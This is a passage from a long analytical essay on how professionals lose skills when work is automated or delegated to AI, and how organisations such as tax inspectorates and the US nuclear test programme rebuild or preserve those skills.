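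The loop is plausible, and it made sense to four people at two other accounting firms. But the researchers built it from interviews held at one firm after the skill was lost, and only four of the interviewees had lost skills themselves. They acknowledge they cannot say when the loss happened. It is also hard to tell which part of the loop mattered most. Testing the accountants every year, for example, might have prevented most of the trouble, however much they trusted the program.

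Throughout those years the accountants remained legally responsible for the reports, even though a program did the calculations. A serious error could mean extra tax for the company or, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant. Yet the accountants submitted reports without examining them, and one said that she copied the program's text when tax officials sent questions.

A tax official who queried a figure could therefore get a correct answer from someone who did not understand it. Asking an organisation to explain itself is a common way to check whether it knows what it is doing, and such answers make that check less reliable.

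### How the accountants relearned the work

The firm first paid consultants from the company that had sold the program, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. This was quick, but the firm's own accountants got no better at the work, except perhaps for what they picked up by watching.

Meanwhile the accountants tried to work out how the program had calculated its figures. They could still open old client records in an offline version, so they copied its tax forms into Excel and compared its results with their own. This solved some of the simpler cases. They also read the program's manual, the tax rules and other literature, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law.

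The accountants discussed harder cases as a group and wrote manuals describing what they had found. The firm held workshops on example cases and sent staff on courses run by the chamber of commerce, and this time attendance was compulsory. It also told team leaders to stop acting as the default source of answers, so that knowledge would spread through the team.

The old records were especially useful because they served as thousands of worked examples with the right answers. The program followed fixed rules and was almost always correct, so an accountant whose figure differed from the program's could assume she had made the mistake. An oversight body that stopped using an AI system because its results were unreliable could not learn from the system's past decisions this way. It would need older cases that people had decided themselves, or some independent way to establish the right answers.

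Experienced accountants were still struggling in November 2016, about a year or more after the change. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, according to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. This was roughly two years after the decision to drop the program, though for the first several months the firm did not know it had anything to rebuild. The researchers do not report whether or when the accountants regained their former level of skill.

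The firm lost the accountant it had appointed as its expert, who was unhappy about the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards. The work also remained much slower. In 2017, one accountant who used to do mainly ordinary bookkeeping was spending most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked. The accounting manager was frustrated because his business had thin profit margins and could not easily afford so much manual work. Even so, he thought the change might be "a good return to the roots", because his staff now had to understand what they were doing. The firm later tried to automate the more repetitive parts again.

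### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The accountants had given up a whole task for years, but doctors who use AI during a colonoscopy give up only part of one. They still guide the camera through the bowel, while the AI marks spots on the screen that might be polyps. The most important polyps to find are adenomas, which can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. They left out the first hundred colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used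 to the system.

All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. In colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from minor to very serious.

The study was observational, and other researchers soon objected to reading it as proof of deskilling. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, and age and sex affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma, but they could not adjust for everything that might have changed between autumn and winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and other trends among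 the possible explanations, and identifies no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skills this way.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists further objections. The study did not report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera, so they may have been hurrying more. Two other measures, the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the number of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly.

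The first of those measures is weak evidence against deskilling. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is roughly the same proportion as the main result, and the study may have been too small to confirm the drop. The figure for advanced adenomas is more reassuring. It stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, which suggests that the doctors were mainly missing less dangerous growths, if they were missing anything.

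Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are also unlikely to have lost a skill in three months, especially since they kept practising it on the days without AI. A change of habit seems more likely. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and looked around less on their own. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who use AI shift their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Replying to this letter and other critics, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

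If the cause was a change of habit, doctors might recover quickly once they stopped using AI. The closest test of this is a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

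| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI had gone than before it arrived. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for odds of detection up to 24% lower. A modest loss is therefore still possible, but one as large as the Polish figure looks unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this is not simply a dispute between rival teams.)

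The Norwegian result fits that idea, but it also fits the simpler explanation that these doctors never lost any skill. The researchers did not test them without AI during the middle phase, so nobody knows whether they had lost any. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they had little reason to depend on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning, so two years of ordinary practice could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

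Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI held up over three years of AI use. This study has the same weakness, because the doctors may have been improving for other reasons. Still, of the three groups of doctors, only the Polish group got worse.

### Pilots and navigators

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and noticing that an instrument had failed. Margondai and colleagues treat this pattern, in which manual skills largely survive but judgement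 about what is going on fades, as the best-established one for other professions.

The evidence on manual skills is less settled than that suggests. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and his co-authors cite aviation research in which too much automation made pilots worse at flying by hand. Both findings may be right, since pilots vary widely in how often they fly by hand.

The Finnish accountants had a problem similar to that of the pilots in the simulator. They could still enter a figure in the right column, but did not notice that a whole step was missing. This is a concern for oversight bodies, because noticing what is missing is a large part of their work.

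Casner and colleagues tested the pilots but did not retrain them, so their results cannot show how many hours of practice would have restored the weaker skills. Pilots train in simulators regularly and presumably regain some lost skill each time, but practising a known emergency on a known date gives them little practice at noticing something unexpected.

The US Navy's return to celestial navigation shows how an organisation can bring back a skill that people elsewhere still have. Navigators used to find their position by measuring the angles of stars above the horizon, but satellite positioning made this seem unnecessary. The Naval Academy dropped its course in the late 1990s, and the Navy ended its remaining training in 2006. The Navy resumed training ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy began teaching the basics again in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites.

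The Navy was well placed to restart this training. The method was in textbooks, and the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, had never stopped teaching it. Many of the Navy's older officers had also learned it before 2006. The Navy therefore probably spent most of the five years before training resumed deciding that the skill was worth having. But the dates show only when lessons started again. A midshipman who has learned the basics in a classroom may still be much less accurate at finding her position on a cloudy night than a navigator who used to do it every day.

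### How much of the recovery has anybody measured?

To measure how fast people recover from relying on automation, researchers would have to test them without it before it arrives, while they rely on it, and repeatedly after it is gone, until their scores stop improving. Each of these studies leaves out at least one of those steps.

| Group | Before automation | While relying on it | After its removal |
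|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish accountants | Not tested | Not tested | Interviews only |
| Polish doctors | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Norwegian doctors | Tested | Not tested | Tested |
| Airline pilots | Not tested | Tested | Not tested |

The Polish and Norwegian results can't be combined to show that doctors lose about six percentage points and then get them back, because the two groups used different AI systems and the researchers counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian researchers also reported only a single average for the whole of the last phase, which could hide a poor first few weeks followed by a recovery.

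The accountants were still relearning after about two years. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss in a later phase, though for the experienced doctors this came only about four months after the AI phase on average. The most likely reason for the difference is that the doctors had kept doing most of the examination themselves, whereas the accountants had left nearly the whole task to a program for seven years. If so, how much of the work people keep doing may matter more than how long they have had the automation. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two jobs differ in many other ways.

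A tax inspectorate could collect the missing figures fairly cheaply. Before introducing an AI system, it could give its auditors twenty old cases with known errors and record how many they found, then repeat the test every year with new cases. If scores fell, it could take the AI away from a few auditors and test them monthly until their scores recovered.

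## Is there a point after which recovery becomes much slower?

The Finnish accountants relearned their work partly by asking each other and colleagues in other departments. If an organisation has lost nearly everybody who knew the work, its recruits have almost nobody to ask. The Benkard-style learning model leaves this out, which is partly why the length of the gap made so little difference in it. Some researchers instead think that recovery time grows slowly with the gap until too few people remain to teach, and then jumps.

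### An agency that runs short of teachers

In an invented example, an agency needs 90 experts, and each expert can train two more in three years, so the number of experts triples every three years. Recovery takes three years if 30 experts are left, six years if ten are left, and about nine if three or four are left. If none are left, the agency has to import the skill or reinvent it.

These recovery times rise more gradually than the threshold claim suggests, with a jump only when the last expert leaves. Each loss of two thirds of the remaining experts adds three years, whether the agency falls from 90 experts to 30 or from three to one.

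A real agency would do worse, because some trainees fail and some experts retire. Suppose four in ten trainees fail, roughly the rate at the FAA's academy, and 30% of the experts retire every three years, just after training their recruits. Ten experts then become 19 (seven who stay and 12 who qualify) instead of 30.

| Experts left | Years to reach 90 with no losses | Years with retirements and failures |
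|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | about 5 |
| 10 | 6 | about 10 |
| 3 or 4 | about 9 | about 15 |
| 1 | about 12 | about 21 |
| 0 | import or reinvent | import or reinvent |

Recovery can stall completely if experts retire as fast as they train replacements. For example, if each expert can take only one trainee, four in ten trainees fail, and 60% of the experts retire every three years, an agency that starts with ten experts will still have ten three years later. It makes no progress until younger people make up more of its staff. This threshold depends on how old and how busy the experts are, not directly on how many there are.

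But in practice, if an agency has few experts, they will also be busy. If it has three experts and enough work for 90, all three will be needed on urgent cases and will have little time to teach. Luck also matters more when there are fewer experts. If each expert has a 30% chance of leaving before her trainees finish, the chance of losing every expert is about 3% with three experts and 30% with only one. In northern Zambia, only three men still made traditional bark cloth until recently, and one of them died in March 2024 at 82, according to EMKP, a programme that documents endangered crafts.

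Recovery also depends on which experts are left. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices pick up tacit knowledge by working beside experts, and growth comes from the best experts each teaching several novices. Automation can slow that growth without reducing the number of entry-level jobs if it moves novices away from the best experts. By the same reasoning, an agency whose last three experts were mediocre could get back to 90 people and still do worse work than before.

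### The Park, Kim and Han model

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical version of the threshold claim. They start from three assumptions: people need some existing capability in order to learn, they need practice, and they forget what they don't use. Their main equation is

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

Here H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. The learning rate is a, the forgetting rate is b, and e is a small residual capacity to relearn from sources such as training programmes and documents. The first half of the equation is learning, which slows as people delegate more and as they approach mastery. The second half is forgetting.

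If an organisation stops using AI altogether, D is 0 and the forgetting term disappears. With the paper's usual values (a = 0.05 and e = 0.01), staff at half of full capability then improve by about 0.013 per unit of time. Staff with no capability improve by 0.0005, about 25 times more slowly. If e were 0, they would never improve in this model, because they would have nothing to build on.

In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when the people around them delegate. This can trap people who have lost a skill, because they have a good reason to keep using the AI and so don't practise. In simulations of 100 people, average capability stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80, but fell to about 0.16 when K was 0.90. Park and colleagues put the threshold for K at around 0.85.

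That threshold applies to losing a skill while AI is available. The results for recovery after the AI has gone are less dramatic. Cutting e by a factor of 25, from 0.25 to 0.01, made recovery take less than three times as long, rising from 28.0 to 77.8 time units. (Solving the equation gives almost exactly these figures if capability starts at 1% and recovery means reaching 50%.) As with the agency, people speed up once they have started, so starting from much less takes only moderately longer.

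Park and colleagues nevertheless call the loss practically irreversible, and write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Their supplement puts the time from zero to half capability at about 2,000 time units, but their equation gives about 92. The larger figure seems to come from assuming that people keep learning at the tiny initial rate, although in the equation they learn faster as they improve. Under the equation, capability always recovers if the AI is gone and e is above zero, so the trap lasts only while people keep delegating.

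### How good is the evidence for the model?

For most of the domains it covers, the model has been fitted to a single observation. The Polish colonoscopy study, for example, found a relative fall of 21% after about 12 weeks, which gives a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week. One adjustable number can always be made to match one observation, so the match doesn't show whether the equation is right, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

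None of these observations shows anyone recovering, either. Park and colleagues cite students whose AI tutor gave them hints instead of answers as a case of full recovery, but those students had shown no decline.

They also treat a failure rate as a percentage loss of skill. Because 38% of pilots failed certain tasks in a simulator, they model pilots as having lost 38% of their capability. If 100 pilots each used to score 72 on a test with a pass mark of 70, and 38 of them slipped to 69, the failure rate would be 38%, but the average score would have fallen by less than 2%.

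The largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The share of people using the internet stands in for D. The model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores with three adjustable numbers, but it presumably starts each country from its own first score. If so, much of the 95% is the lasting difference between countries like Finland and Indonesia. A rival model of steady exponential decay fitted slightly better but ranked lower because it had to estimate a separate starting level for every country.

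A more basic problem is that PISA tests different children each time, so a fall in scores means that the new pupils have learned less than earlier ones did, not that anyone has forgotten what they learned.

The latest scores are mixed evidence for the model. Qazinform's *PISA 2025* reports that the average mathematics score in OECD countries fell by another 9 points from 2022 to 2025. Since 2015 it has fallen by 22 points, compared with 8 among participants outside the OECD, according to The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows*. That fits the model, since OECD countries are mostly rich and internet use is generally higher in rich countries. But Ashman (2026), in *A first look at PISA 2025*, notes that England's results have roughly held since 2022 while Scotland and Wales have continued to decline in reading and mathematics. He attributes this to different education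 policies, and internet use can hardly differ enough between the three to explain the gap in their results.

The irreversibility comes mostly from the assumption that learning is proportional to existing capability. This is reasonable for a craft that apprentices must learn from a master, but much less so for a subject that people can learn from a textbook. Park and colleagues write that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

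### What would tell a threshold from steady decay?

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, makes the condition for a threshold explicit. In his model, people maintain their ability to handle unfamiliar problems by exploring: they diagnose problems, try alternatives and correct mistakes themselves. The stock of this ability, z, changes as follows:

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

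The amount of exploration is s, and η and ρ are the rates at which people build and lose the ability. Whether recovery has a threshold depends on the exponent γ. If γ is above 1, rebuilding has increasing returns, meaning that an hour of exploration adds disproportionately more when there are already mentors and established routines. A workforce whose ability falls below a certain level then keeps declining even after the AI is gone, unless somebody retrains it. If γ is below 1, recovery is smooth.

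With Battu's illustrative values (γ = 2, η = 4, ρ = 1 and s = 0.85), the point of no return is about 5% of full capacity. Nobody has measured these values in a real organisation.

In the invented agency, each expert trained two people however many colleagues she had, which corresponds to γ = 1, so there was no threshold above zero experts. Whether a real agency has one depends on whether its last few experts teach less effectively than they would in a full team. The sapphire measurements suggest that one visiting expert can be enough, at least if the pupils are already good physicists. A threshold is more likely in an agency whose last three experts are overloaded with urgent work.

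Another model has a tipping point for the knowledge of a whole society. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, argue that if AI advice is accurate enough, people may stop making the effort that produces shared knowledge, until that knowledge disappears. According to a summary from MIT, their route to recovery is a temporary moratorium on AI agents until shared knowledge has passed the tipping point again, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly people reduce their effort when AI improves, which is the model's pivotal quantity. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model has no overlapping generations, a gap that bears on who is left to teach, and that including them would change its results on stability.

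Researchers could test for a threshold by taking AI away from groups that had relied on it for different lengths of time and measuring their unaided work every month. If there is a threshold, some groups should recover while others that started only slightly worse hardly improve, whereas if skill decays steadily, recovery time should increase gradually with the amount of skill lost.

The shape of the recovery would also help. In the Park, Kim and Han equation, people who have lost nearly everything improve very slowly at first and fastest around the halfway point, but people who are relearning something usually make their biggest gains early.

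Battu proposes randomly assigning some of the groups to retraining. If the groups without retraining also recover eventually, they were just slow to recover. If they don't recover, but the retrained groups do and stay recovered after the training stops, that is good evidence of a threshold.

### Skills revived without the old practitioners

By the early nineteenth century, the Inughuit of north-west Greenland no longer had kayaks, bows or leisters (pronged fishing spears). About 16 migrants from Baffin Island later taught them these skills again (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018, *Introducing the North Water*). The migrants arrived in the early 1860s, and their leader decided to leave about six years later (*Living in an oasis*). The Inughuit had therefore gone without kayaks for at least four decades, and probably much longer, but seem to have relearned how to make them within a few years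 of meeting someone who knew.

*Life around the North Water ecosystem* mentions other causes of the loss besides a shortage of teachers: isolation, a shrinking population and the need for wood, which European ships later brought. Still, the case supports both sides of the argument. The Inughuit did not reinvent the kayak by themselves, although they lived beside some of the richest hunting waters in the Arctic. But once they had teachers, they recovered it quickly despite the long gap.

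When Khmer Rouge rule ended in 1979, Cambodia had a few medical practitioners left but almost nobody to train new ones. The regime, which took power in 1975, had killed most of the country's educated people. Only 45 doctors and 128 medical students survived, and no professors remained, according to *Is enhancing the professionalism of healthcare providers critical to tackling antimicrobial resistance*. The main medical school reopened in 1980. *Evolution of policies on human resources for health* (Witter, Bertone and colleagues, 2017) describes how people with more knowledge trained people with none, with uneven results because there were too few expert trainers. *A Comprehensive Framework for Human Resources for Health System Development* reports that a 1993 survey found 22,000 health workers of varying ability.

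Cambodia's five medical schools now produce 600 to 700 doctors a year, but *Strengthening Faculty Development through Regional and Global Collaboration* reports 1.1 doctors per 10,000 people, against a regional average of 7.7. That implies roughly 1,900 doctors, so the number has doubled about every eight years since 1979. The invented agency doubled in just over three years, even with its retirements and failures. But medical training takes longer than three years, and Cambodia was poor and at war for much of the period, so a shortage of teachers can explain only part of the slow growth.

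Foreign experts sped up the rebuilding of psychiatry in Cambodia. Between 1994 and 2004, programmes with the University of Oslo and the International Organization for Migration trained 26 psychiatrists, and a Cambodian university then took over the training. But according to *Mental health services in Cambodia*, training opportunities shrank when the foreign money ended, and by 2012 an estimated 30% of the psychiatrists no longer worked in clinical mental healthcare.

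If there are no teachers anywhere, people can work from documents or from first principles. Asmus, in *Bridging the past and present by skill*, tried medieval bell casting with a twelfth-century treatise as his guide. People who smelt copper in reconstructed Bronze Age furnaces have no treatise. Kent Archaeology's *The importance of experimental archaeology* reports that a one-inch gap between the bellows nozzle and the furnace made the fire hotter and steadier, and more of the ore turned into metal. Like the length of the wires in Collins's laser, this is a detail a visitor to a working furnace might have noticed in an afternoon.

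These experimenters started with modern chemistry, so they can't be sure they are using the old methods. For most purposes that doesn't matter if their methods produce copper. Similarly, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that a country could partly reinvent the bomb, and the nuclear agency made Fogbank again after almost everyone who understood its production had gone.

Losing the last practitioner probably doesn't make recovery impossible, though successful revivals are much easier to find than failed ones. It does make the recovery time hard to predict. An agency that can borrow a few experts may be back at work within a few years, as the Inughuit were with their kayaks. Without them, it has to rediscover details like the one-inch gap by itself.

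## Can an unused capability be kept ready for quick restoration?

An agency that expects to need a skill again can try to keep some of it instead of rebuilding it later. It can maintain a warm base, a small ongoing activity that it can expand when needed. It can also sign up a reserve cadre, a group of trained people outside the regular staff whom it can call back. A third option is knowledge capture, recording what experts know in documents, interviews or videos before they leave.

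The United States has used all of these methods to stay ready to resume nuclear testing, and its officials and auditors have described the results in unusual detail. But it has not tested a weapon this way since 1992, so nobody knows whether the official estimates of its readiness are right.

### How long would a nuclear test take to prepare?

In 1993 President Clinton directed the Department of Energy to be able to conduct an underground nuclear test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. The department's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011) explains that a test normally took about 18 months to prepare even when the country was testing regularly. The directive therefore allowed 6 to 18 extra months to make up for whatever the department had lost.

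Later estimates covered very different kinds of test:

| Year | Time needed | What the estimate covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 24–36 months | A test with full instruments |
| 2006 | 24 months, or less for a simple test | NNSA's own assessment after three years of extra work |
| 2010 | 6–10 months | A very simple test for political purposes, with legal waivers and extra money |
| 2010 | 24–36 months | A test to solve a problem with an existing weapon, on the same assumptions |
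| 2010 | Up to 60 months | A test for a new kind of weapon, on the same assumptions |
| 2022 | 36 months | An existing weapon and limited instruments, if legal barriers can be overcome |

The 2010 estimates came from a task force that included the directors of all three weapons laboratories. The Department of Energy admitted that its estimates had held steady or improved since 2009 even though the equipment and preparations had worsened. It had changed the estimates by assuming that the president would declare an emergency and waive most of the relevant laws.

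The waivers make a big difference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), a 2012 National Academies study concluded that environmental, health and safety rules affected the response time more than technical work did. In 2009 the Nevada site's contractor expected the safety studies alone to take nearly four years, longer than the three-year limit.

An oversight body could seldom restart faster by waiving its ordinary rules. A president can waive a safety study and still carry out a test explosion, but a tax inspectorate that ignored a company's right to reply would probably lose the case on appeal. An estimate that assumes the ordinary rules is therefore a better guide to how long such a body would take to restart.

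The simple test would also be only a first step towards restoring the earlier capability. In 2011 the department said that it could not resume a continuous testing programme like the one before 1992 and had no plan to acquire that ability. None of the official figures covers the time needed to return to former performance.

### What stayed in use, and what went into storage

The warm base consists mainly of subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with explosives underground without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The teams have to handle plutonium, work in tunnels and take very fast measurements, as they would for a nuclear test. The country had carried out 34 of these experiments by August 2025.

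Subcritical experiments work best as practice for a nuclear test when they closely resemble one. For the Unicorn experiment in 2006, the team used a vertical arrangement for the first time, similar to the one for lowering a bomb into a test shaft. This exposed many problems that earlier experiments had not. The Department of Energy credited Unicorn, along with new equipment and updated procedures, with restoring a "solid 24-month readiness capability".

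Skills and machines that only a full nuclear test requires got much less use. Small cranes with other jobs at the site remained fit for nuclear work, while the huge drilling rig for test shafts had been in storage since the mid-1990s. The site could not easily have hired a replacement, because the two or three companies that used to drill such holes no longer did so. (Most of those involved thought that the site already had enough holes.)

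Auditors were less confident than the managers. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Test Readiness Program* (2002) found that in five years the Nevada office and its contractors had lost nearly half of their staff with testing experience. Almost half of those remaining could retire within another five years. Some equipment could no longer be repaired, and hundreds of computer programs needed rewriting for newer machines.

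The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of Test Readiness at the Nevada Test Site* (2009) reported further decline. The contractor had 183 important posts to fill for a test and 122 qualified employees. Even after assigning 46 of them to more than one post, it could not fill 34 posts. Thirty of the 122 had never taken part in a nuclear test. Training had shrunk to tabletop exercises and lunchtime seminars, which did not cover some of the work.

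By 2011 the contractor had only 26 unfilled posts, but this is weak evidence of recovery. Experienced people were still retiring, nobody was paying to train their replacements, and the Department of Energy said it could not fully evaluate a replacement's competence. The lists were also out of date. Los Alamos had last supplied its data in 2003, and some of its posts counted as vacant because the people assigned to them no longer appeared in the laboratory's directory.

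The NNSA's leaders told the auditors in 2002 that they could resume testing in time to deal with a problem in the stockpile, and in 2009 the site's managers were confident of meeting the deadline. They may have been right, since people working on other experiments could have joined the effort, and newer instruments reduced the need for old ones. But they had no way to check their estimates.

### A small budget that kept shrinking

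Readiness cost very little compared with the weapons programme as a whole. In 2002 the Nevada office said its planned $10 million a year left the deadline "at risk", and that another $5 million a year would secure it. From 2004 to 2009 the NNSA spent an average of $15.7 million a year, against an estimated need of $17.5 million. Even $17.5 million is about a tenth of one percent of what the agency received for weapons activities in fiscal 2026.

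The comparison is a little misleading because the readiness budget covered only the extra costs. The laboratories' ordinary work, which cost billions, kept most of the people and buildings in use.

The Bush administration wanted to cut the preparation time to 18 months. The government's Nuclear Weapons Council approved the change in September 2002, and officials expected the change to take three years, according to the Arms Control Association. In July 2003 the House refused to fund it, for reasons reproduced in AIP's *House Rejects Funding for Change in Nuclear Weapons Testing Posture* (2003). Congress eventually approved $24.9 million but told the agency to meet the existing 24-month standard first, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research*.

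Test readiness has had no separate budget since fiscal 2010. A House committee commended the NNSA for not requesting one, arguing that diplomatic concerns and local opposition made a test impossible. This was reasonable, because even $17.5 million a year is too much to pay for a capability a country will never use.

Congress had also required a report on test readiness every two years, but by the seventh report, in 2011, the readiness budget was gone. Requiring an agency to report on a capability evidently doesn't guarantee funding for it.

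### The call to resume testing

In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume nuclear testing "immediately". About ten weeks later, a supporter of testing wrote in Military Times' *Why the US should resume testing its nuclear arsenal* (2026) that it was unclear what anyone had done to resume it, and that the necessary infrastructure and know-how had atrophied.

In March 2026, the government was still considering what the president's order meant. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators that month that it had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. The NNSA then asked for $7 billion more for weapons activities in fiscal 2027, but ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line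 item* (2026) reported that the request had no budget line for nuclear testing.

The energy secretary, Chris Wright, told another Senate committee in May that there was still no technical need for an explosive nuclear test, though the president might want one for other reasons. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported his remarks in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*. On 30 September the NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests.

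If the 36 months began with Trump's announcement, they will end in October 2028. But a team can't start preparing seriously until somebody chooses between a simple demonstration and a fully instrumented test. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the first year about whether the readiness estimates were right. As with Congress's technology office, a political decision can take longer than any plan for restoring the skill allows.

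### Keeping design teams in practice

Designers may need a warm base even more than the people who run the test site. McNamara (2002), in *Representing Time*, describes how novices at Los Alamos used to learn by joining teams that designed, built and tested experimental devices. A project could take from six months to five years, but several overlapped, so the laboratory went through the whole process several times a year.

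The projects also brought physicists, engineers and machinists together, and let experienced staff find out whether they were right. When testing stopped, the laboratory lost its main way of training people and of checking weapons.

This suggests that small projects should take a design all the way to a finished object. Barrow's designers had plenty of work on surface ships and still struggled with a submarine. A weapons designer who only adjusts computer models might have similar trouble when someone has to build her design.

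The NNSA is now trying something closer to full projects. Congress told it to set up a rapid capabilities programme, and it has formed a team to "rapidly develop advanced system prototypes", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*. The programme's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 is $499 million, up from $305 million for the offices it brings together. The programme is meant to deliver weapons sooner, and any benefit to the designers' skills would be a by-product.

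In July 2026 GAO found that the agency had planned more carefully for facilities than for its workforce. Its 20-year plan for science and engineering ranked 46 investments in facilities. The agency had also collected estimates of workforce costs but never fully analysed them. Officials said they had concentrated on facilities because that part had a deadline. They have since told GAO what they plan to do about the rest.

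### The Retiree Corps

A reserve cadre costs less than a warm base because its members need little or no pay until they are called up. In 1997 the Nevada office created one, the Retiree Corps, for former employees who had worked on nuclear tests. They could advise current staff, train new employees, help with archives and perhaps fill vacant posts.

By 2011 the corps had about 74 members. The department had used at least a fifth of the corps's present and former members for readiness work. That figure does not show whether the others were unsuitable or nobody had asked them. The 2002 auditors had found that many volunteers had done nothing for the readiness programme since retiring. The records did not show what each person was qualified to do, or whether they could still do it. A related mentoring scheme attracted too few participants.

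The Department of Energy said the corps was becoming less useful because its members were getting older, some were in poor health, they knew equipment the site no longer used, and they did not know the current safety rules. The average experienced employee was almost 53 in 2002 and would be about 77 in 2026.

A reserve of this kind lasts only if people who have recently done the work keep joining it. The corps could still recruit new retirees, but none had worked on a nuclear test since 1992. The FAA could keep calling back retired controllers for more than a decade because controllers with recent experience kept retiring. A reserve cadre therefore works well for covering a sudden staff shortage but poorly for preserving a skill that nobody is using.

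Even a recently retired expert may be unable to return to work right away without a current licence or security clearance. Suppose a tax inspectorate keeps a list of retired auditors. If their professional licences have lapsed, they can't sign an audit until they renew them. If they need a new security clearance to see the files, they could wait more than a year, as many of the FBI's linguists did. They would also have to learn any changes to tax law since they left.

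The inspectorate could avoid most of these problems by paying each person to work on real cases for ten days a year. Twenty people working ten days each would cost about as much as one full-time auditor. The inspectorate would also find out every year who was still good at the job.

### Records that people use

Knowledge capture has the lowest running cost because no staff have to be paid to maintain their skills. When it fails, the usual reason is that nobody notices gaps in the records until the people who could have filled them are gone, as the makers of Fogbank found.

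The Nevada office recorded some of its knowledge in a computer model called the Decision Support System, which simulated the steps of an underground test. The office relied on the simulation instead of practising every step. But in 2002 the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that the model could only show how people had done the work in 1992, when somebody might work 48 hours without a break on one task. Safety rules no longer allowed this, so the same task would take longer or need more people. The auditors recommended updating the model, but the NNSA did not agree.

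Data from the old nuclear tests have been much more useful. The laboratories compare them with their computer models when they judge whether existing weapons still work. Scientists who use the records this way have a reason to notice a missing measurement or a confusing label, and for years they could ask someone who had been at the tests.

It is much harder to say whether a newcomer could do a whole job from records. Christopher Ford, then at the Hudson Institute, interviewed experts for a 2010 paper on whether countries could give up nuclear weapons but stay able to rebuild them. Some doubted that people who had never built or tested the current American designs could reproduce them quickly and reliably years later. Ford wrote that this "might scarcely be possible at all", in a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus. This is only an opinion, but it is consistent with Collins's finding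 that nobody built the laser from written sources alone.

An organisation can test its records while its experts are still there. It could ask a recruit to do the job using only them while an expert watches. Every time she got stuck, the expert would write down what she needed to know. This would take longer than an exit interview, but it should turn up details that the expert would never have thought to mention.

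### Keeping an inspectorate able to work without AI

For an oversight body, the obvious warm base is a fixed share of cases that staff decide without AI. Suppose a tax inspectorate handles 3,000 cases a year. An unaided audit takes ten working days, and an audit with AI takes two. If the auditors use AI for everything, they need 6,000 days. If they do a tenth of the cases unaided, they need 8,400:

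300 × 10 + 2,700 × 2 = 8,400

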